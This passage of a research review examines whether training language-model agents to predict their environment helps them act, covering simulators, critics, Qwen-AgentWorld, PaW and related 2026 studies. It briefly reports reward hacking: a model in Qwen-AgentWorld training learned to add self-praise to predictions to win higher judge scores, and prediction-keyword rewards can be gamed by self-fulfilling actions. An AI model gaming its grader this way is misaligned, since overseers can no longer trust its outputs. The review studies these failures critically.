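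A simulator should help most where a mistake can't be undone, such as stepping into a hole in the ice or pushing a box into a corner. The results weakly support this. Averaged over the nine models, access to the simulator raised success by 0.2 percentage points on the lake and 1.0 in Sokoban, but lowered it by 3.2 in the house and 4.7 with the robot arm, where an agent can usually correct a wrong move. GPT-5 gained 12 points on the lake and 8 in Sokoban. However, the reported call rates for those two games are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 attempts at each, so GPT-5's gains amount to about eight more successes on the lake and five more in Sokoban.

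Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the failures. Some agents simulated and replanned repeatedly without acting, and others misread the simulator's output. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess. For example, an agent that simulates only the left passage and finds it safe will go left without discovering that the right one is shorter. When the researchers required a simulation before every real action, average success fell in all four tasks.

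Part of the damage may come from the experiment's rules. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, simulated and real actions count towards the same limit, so an agent with 20 turns can make at most ten real moves if it must simulate before each one. Agents that made more simulator calls also failed more often, but a hard game could cause both. The study therefore shows that models up to GPT-5 used an optional simulator badly, not that accurate predictions are useless to them.

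### Letting code compare the outcomes

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much predictions help when the agent doesn't have to decide how to use them. The agent, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, plays ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step it proposes four actions. A world model, trained from the same base model, predicts what the agent would observe after each one. A critic then estimates the chance of completing the task from each predicted observation, and code carries out the action with the highest estimate.

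| How the code chose the action | Games solved |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 54.4% |
| Most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Best outcome predicted by the base model | 61.7% |
| Best outcome predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Best true outcome, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

The voting baseline also uses four proposals, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. Learned predictions raised the baseline's score by 9.5 points, about 70% of the increase from perfect knowledge of the next step. This agent's alternatives were always compared, unlike those of the agents with the optional simulator, but the two studies also used different models and mostly different tasks.

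When two actions had different estimated chances of success, the critic ranked the better one higher only 57% of the time. But among the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it ranked 11 correctly. Prediction seems to have helped mainly at a few decisions where the choice mattered a lot.

### Training a model to predict its environment

An agent could learn to predict before it learns to act, instead of consulting a predictor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to simulate the environment. The model receives earlier commands and their outputs, plus a new command, and must predict what the terminal will show next. It does the same for six other settings, including web search, software repair and phone apps.

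The training has three stages. The first continues pretraining on texts about subjects such as law and medicine, and on recorded interactions drawn from a collection of more than ten million. The training program mostly ignores outputs that add no new information, such as a repeat of the tool's input. In the second stage, the model learns to imitate 7,094 examples that each contain reasoning about the next output, followed by a prediction of it. The third stage is reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. Another language model scores each prediction against the real output for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and programs check some predictions exactly. During this stage, the model learned to add self-praise to its predictions because the judging model gave such predictions higher scores. The team countered this with the exact checks and stricter scoring.

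To test whether learning to predict also improves an agent, the team applied only the reinforcement-learning stage to a 35-billion-parameter model that had no previous training of this kind. The model trained on single predictions and used no tools. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, terminal tasks | 33.3 | 39.6 |
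| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, harder software repairs | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval, everyday digital work | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench, everyday digital work | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4, calling functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The gains are substantial, and the last three tests cover settings that were absent from the prediction training. The team attributes the gains to better foresight. They searched the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench for explicit predictions of what the terminal would do and compared each with what happened. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

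A better prediction can change a plan, as in one task where the agent had to set up the Postfix mail server to deliver mailing-list messages to the list software. The model wrote a routing rule for these messages both before and after prediction training, and both times Postfix rejected them because it didn't recognise the recipient. The earlier version predicted that Postfix would check the recipient only after applying the rule, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. The later version predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first and never reach the rule. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and its solution passed the tests.

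LeCun's argument looks right in this case, because trying variations was useless without an idea of how the server worked. But the team selected the example, and the agent had already seen a real error message that indicated where to look. The rise in accuracy is also only a correlation. It covers only turns in which a model happened to write a prediction, and those situations may have been easier for one version than for the other.

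Another result from the same work is a reason for caution about crediting the improvement to prediction training. In a separate experiment, the team tested the released Qwen model of the same size, which was not trained to predict an environment. It scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, almost the same as the prediction-trained model's 64.9 and 49.4. The team says the prediction-trained model started from one that had only been pretrained and then trained to imitate examples. Almost any reinforcement learning that rewards careful reasoning over long texts might have improved such a model, with or without prediction.

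### Better knowledge of consequences, or just more training?

To separate the two explanations, researchers can give an agent the same amount of extra training with the consequences scrambled. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, did this with a method called PaW. During ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and then sees what happens, but the training program uses only the reward. PaW also trains the same model to predict the text that came back after each action. The combined objective is

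L = L_reward + λ L_prediction, with λ = 1 − R̄ / R_max

where R̄ is the average reward of a group of attempts and R_max is the highest possible reward. If the agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at a task, prediction gets a weight of 0.75, and the weight shrinks as the agent improves.

Training an agent to predict every token of a web page with the standard loss made it perform worse than no prediction training. A shop's page contains product numbers that nobody could foresee, and the standard loss has the largest gradients on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. For a token with a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of 0.99. PaW uses a loss that multiplies this by the token's probability, which reduces it to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01.

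The table shows the control experiment, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and true outcomes | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Reward and outcomes shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Reward and random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Shuffling the outcomes keeps the same words and roughly the same amount of training but removes most of the gain, so most of the gain came from learning which action has which result. The method adds about 2% to training time and memory, and nothing when the agent acts. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the benefit shrank to 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. It was only about 1 point on search questions with the same training algorithm. One small Llama model went from 4% to 62% on WebShop. It had almost never succeeded, so it could learn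 almost nothing from reward alone, but it could still learn what its actions did from every failed attempt. The Qwen Team cites similar work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who roughly doubled an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Teaching an agent to predict outcomes before teaching it to act can also work, but the results depend on how prediction is taught. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several training sequences on ALFWorld. One used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close enough in meaning to the real observation, and another trained the model to reproduce the observation word for word.

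| Training | Familiar kinds of games | Unfamiliar kinds of games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.6% |
| Prediction by meaning only | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward only | 84.6% | 71.9% |
| Prediction by meaning, then reward | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Prediction word for word, then reward | 66.4% | 55.2% |

The benefit of predicting first was about four times as large in unfamiliar games as in familiar ones, as expected if the agent had learned something general about the effects of its actions. However, the agent that learned to predict by meaning also had one more stage of training than the agent that learned from reward alone. The word-for-word version shows that an extra stage of training on the same environment isn't enough by itself, but it isn't a clean control because that stage had already damaged the model, which then solved only 2% of unfamiliar games.

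Xu and colleagues have other evidence that the two kinds of training teach different things. They merged the parameters of a model trained only to predict with those of a model trained only on reward, which raised average success from 78.3% to 83.2% without further training. They also found that both kinds of training changed how the network responds to many of the same input features, but pushed its outputs in nearly unrelated directions. Removing the main output directions of the prediction training from the later reward training caused essentially no loss in performance, so the agent's ability to act wasn't just a refinement of its ability to predict.

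The same study provides some evidence against the claim that good action requires good prediction. Training on reward alone raised average success from 18% to 78% but made the model worse at predicting the next observation. The researchers tested these predictions without letting the model reason first, so it might still have predicted well in its chain of thought. When prediction training came first, the model kept most of the resulting improvement in its predictions after the reward training.

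Gao and colleagues also tried using their comparison of predicted outcomes during training instead of when the agent chooses an action. In a preliminary experiment, they labelled the action with the best predicted outcome at about 8,000 decision points and trained the policy to prefer it. The policy then solved 65.3% of games without using the comparison, up from 57.1%. When the labels came from majority voting instead, with the same data and number of updates, it solved 56.9%. This control is better than most because only the source of the labels differed.

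Their full method repeats this throughout training and also uses the predicted outcomes to improve the critic. With a similar number of real steps, it solved 87.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 63.5% for PPO, the algorithm it builds on. On ScienceWorld, which sets harder tasks based on school science, the figures were 52.9% and 39.3%. Not all of the difference is due to prediction, because the strongest improved versions of PPO that the researchers tested matched the full method on ALFWorld and came within 6.5 points of it on ScienceWorld.

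PaW and this method both produce agents that act without using a world model. Prediction improved these agents by changing what they learned to do during training, as the searches did for AlphaZero's network.

### Scoring predictions in the chain of thought

Zhang and colleagues kept prediction in the agent's reasoning. Before each action, their agent writes how it expects the task to unfold, a few keywords for the milestones, an analysis and its confidence of success. After the attempt, the training program rewards keywords that match what happened and scores the confidence q with

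I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The squared term rewards honesty. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% costs it 0.21 on average, while stating 90% costs 0.57. The keywords are easier to exploit. An agent that predicts "search for the director" can make this come true by searching for the director, which says little about whether it can foresee what the search engine will return.

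The researchers first taught the agent to write such predictions. It learned the form but often made up the content, which they call the "format-capability gap". They then added predictions earlier in training, while the model was learning from a huge collection of recorded agent sessions. Another language model, which could see how each session continued, summarized what came next and inserted the summary before an action. The table gives a two-billion-parameter model's average scores on seven sets of search questions after reinforcement learning.

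| Agent's reasoning | Ordinary recordings | Recordings with predictions inserted |
|---|---|---|
| No written predictions | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Written predictions | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| Written predictions, scored for accuracy | | 50.6 |

Both columns start from the same recordings, so the comparison partly controls for extra training on the environment. The inserted predictions helped only when the agent also wrote its own while acting, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from looking ahead during the task. But the differences are a few points, the written predictions also give the agent more tokens to compute with, and the summaries may have passed on some of the other model's knowledge. On competition mathematics, where there is no outside world to predict, the full method improved the average score only from 28.0% to 29.5%. Writing a prediction at every step also slows the agent down.

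Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, apply the idea to problems in which each trial is expensive, such as designing molecules. The agent proposes a molecule, predicts five of its properties and then submits it for evaluation. The reward for each step is

r = (1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error)

where α sets how much accuracy counts. With 3,000 evaluations, the system's best molecules scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the best of six other methods. The results varied between runs by about as much as this difference. The system proposed fewer duplicates than most of its rivals, but its molecules were the least varied on average. Only 64% of its proposals were valid molecules, while the others managed between 91% and 100%. Those rivals include genetic algorithms and other methods that work quite differently, so their scores don't isolate the effect of predicting.

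Rewarding accuracy can also favour predictable choices. If α = 0.2, a molecule with a score of 0.80 and a prediction error of 0.05 earns a reward of 0.83, while a better molecule with a score of 0.84 and an error of 0.40 earns only 0.79. The agent would learn to prefer the molecule it can predict more accurately, although a chemist would want the better one.

Even a large gain would not show that an agent acts on what it writes. A good way to test this would be to replace the written prediction in the mail-server example with a false one, that Postfix applies the routing rule first, and see whether the later version of the model goes back to changing the rule.

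### When to try and when to predict

An agent often has an alternative to predicting, which is to act and see what happens. Ignoring false alarms, predicting first is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the action has a bad effect, d is the share of such effects that the prediction catches, L is the loss and c is the cost of predicting. Suppose p is 10%, d is 50% and a prediction takes 20 seconds. If the agent can undo the damage in a minute, predicting saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 seconds on average, so it should just try the command. If the damage takes 40 hours to repair, predicting saves two hours.

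Trying an action also gives an agent information that reasoning cannot, such as what is in a closed cupboard. Gao and colleagues' world model predicted the exact text of 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed objects it hadn't seen. Similarly, the best model in the Qwen Team's tests scored 68 out of 100 for predicting the output of software tools but only 38 for predicting search results, which depend on what is on the web that day.

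Observing the result of each step also stops errors from building up, so an agent that can run a command, read the output and correct itself doesn't need to predict several steps correctly in advance. This may be why a language-model agent can do so well with little foresight when it works in a disposable copy of a computer.

Agents can still practice in predicted environments instead of real ones, much as in Sutton's Dyna. The Qwen Team trained one agent on a live search engine and another entirely on search results invented by its largest prediction model. On real searches, the first agent scored 45.6 and the second scored 50.3. The team told the model to leave the full answer out of its summaries, so the agent learned to open pages and read them. Simulated training was much less useful without such detailed instructions. In a test with office and business software, simulated training without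 detailed instructions lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5, while training with them raised it to 36.1.

Prediction matters more when a trial is expensive or irreversible. An agent that rejects a molecule because of a good prediction avoids an evaluation that might take a week of laboratory work. If an action can't be undone, the agent learns the result too late to avoid it. The benchmarks in these studies provide little evidence about such cases, because a household game or a simulated shop restarts after every failure. They measure how often agents succeed, without distinguishing harmless failures from destructive ones.

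High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an agent will foresee rare damage. Most terminal commands have ordinary effects, so a model can predict nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong about a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.
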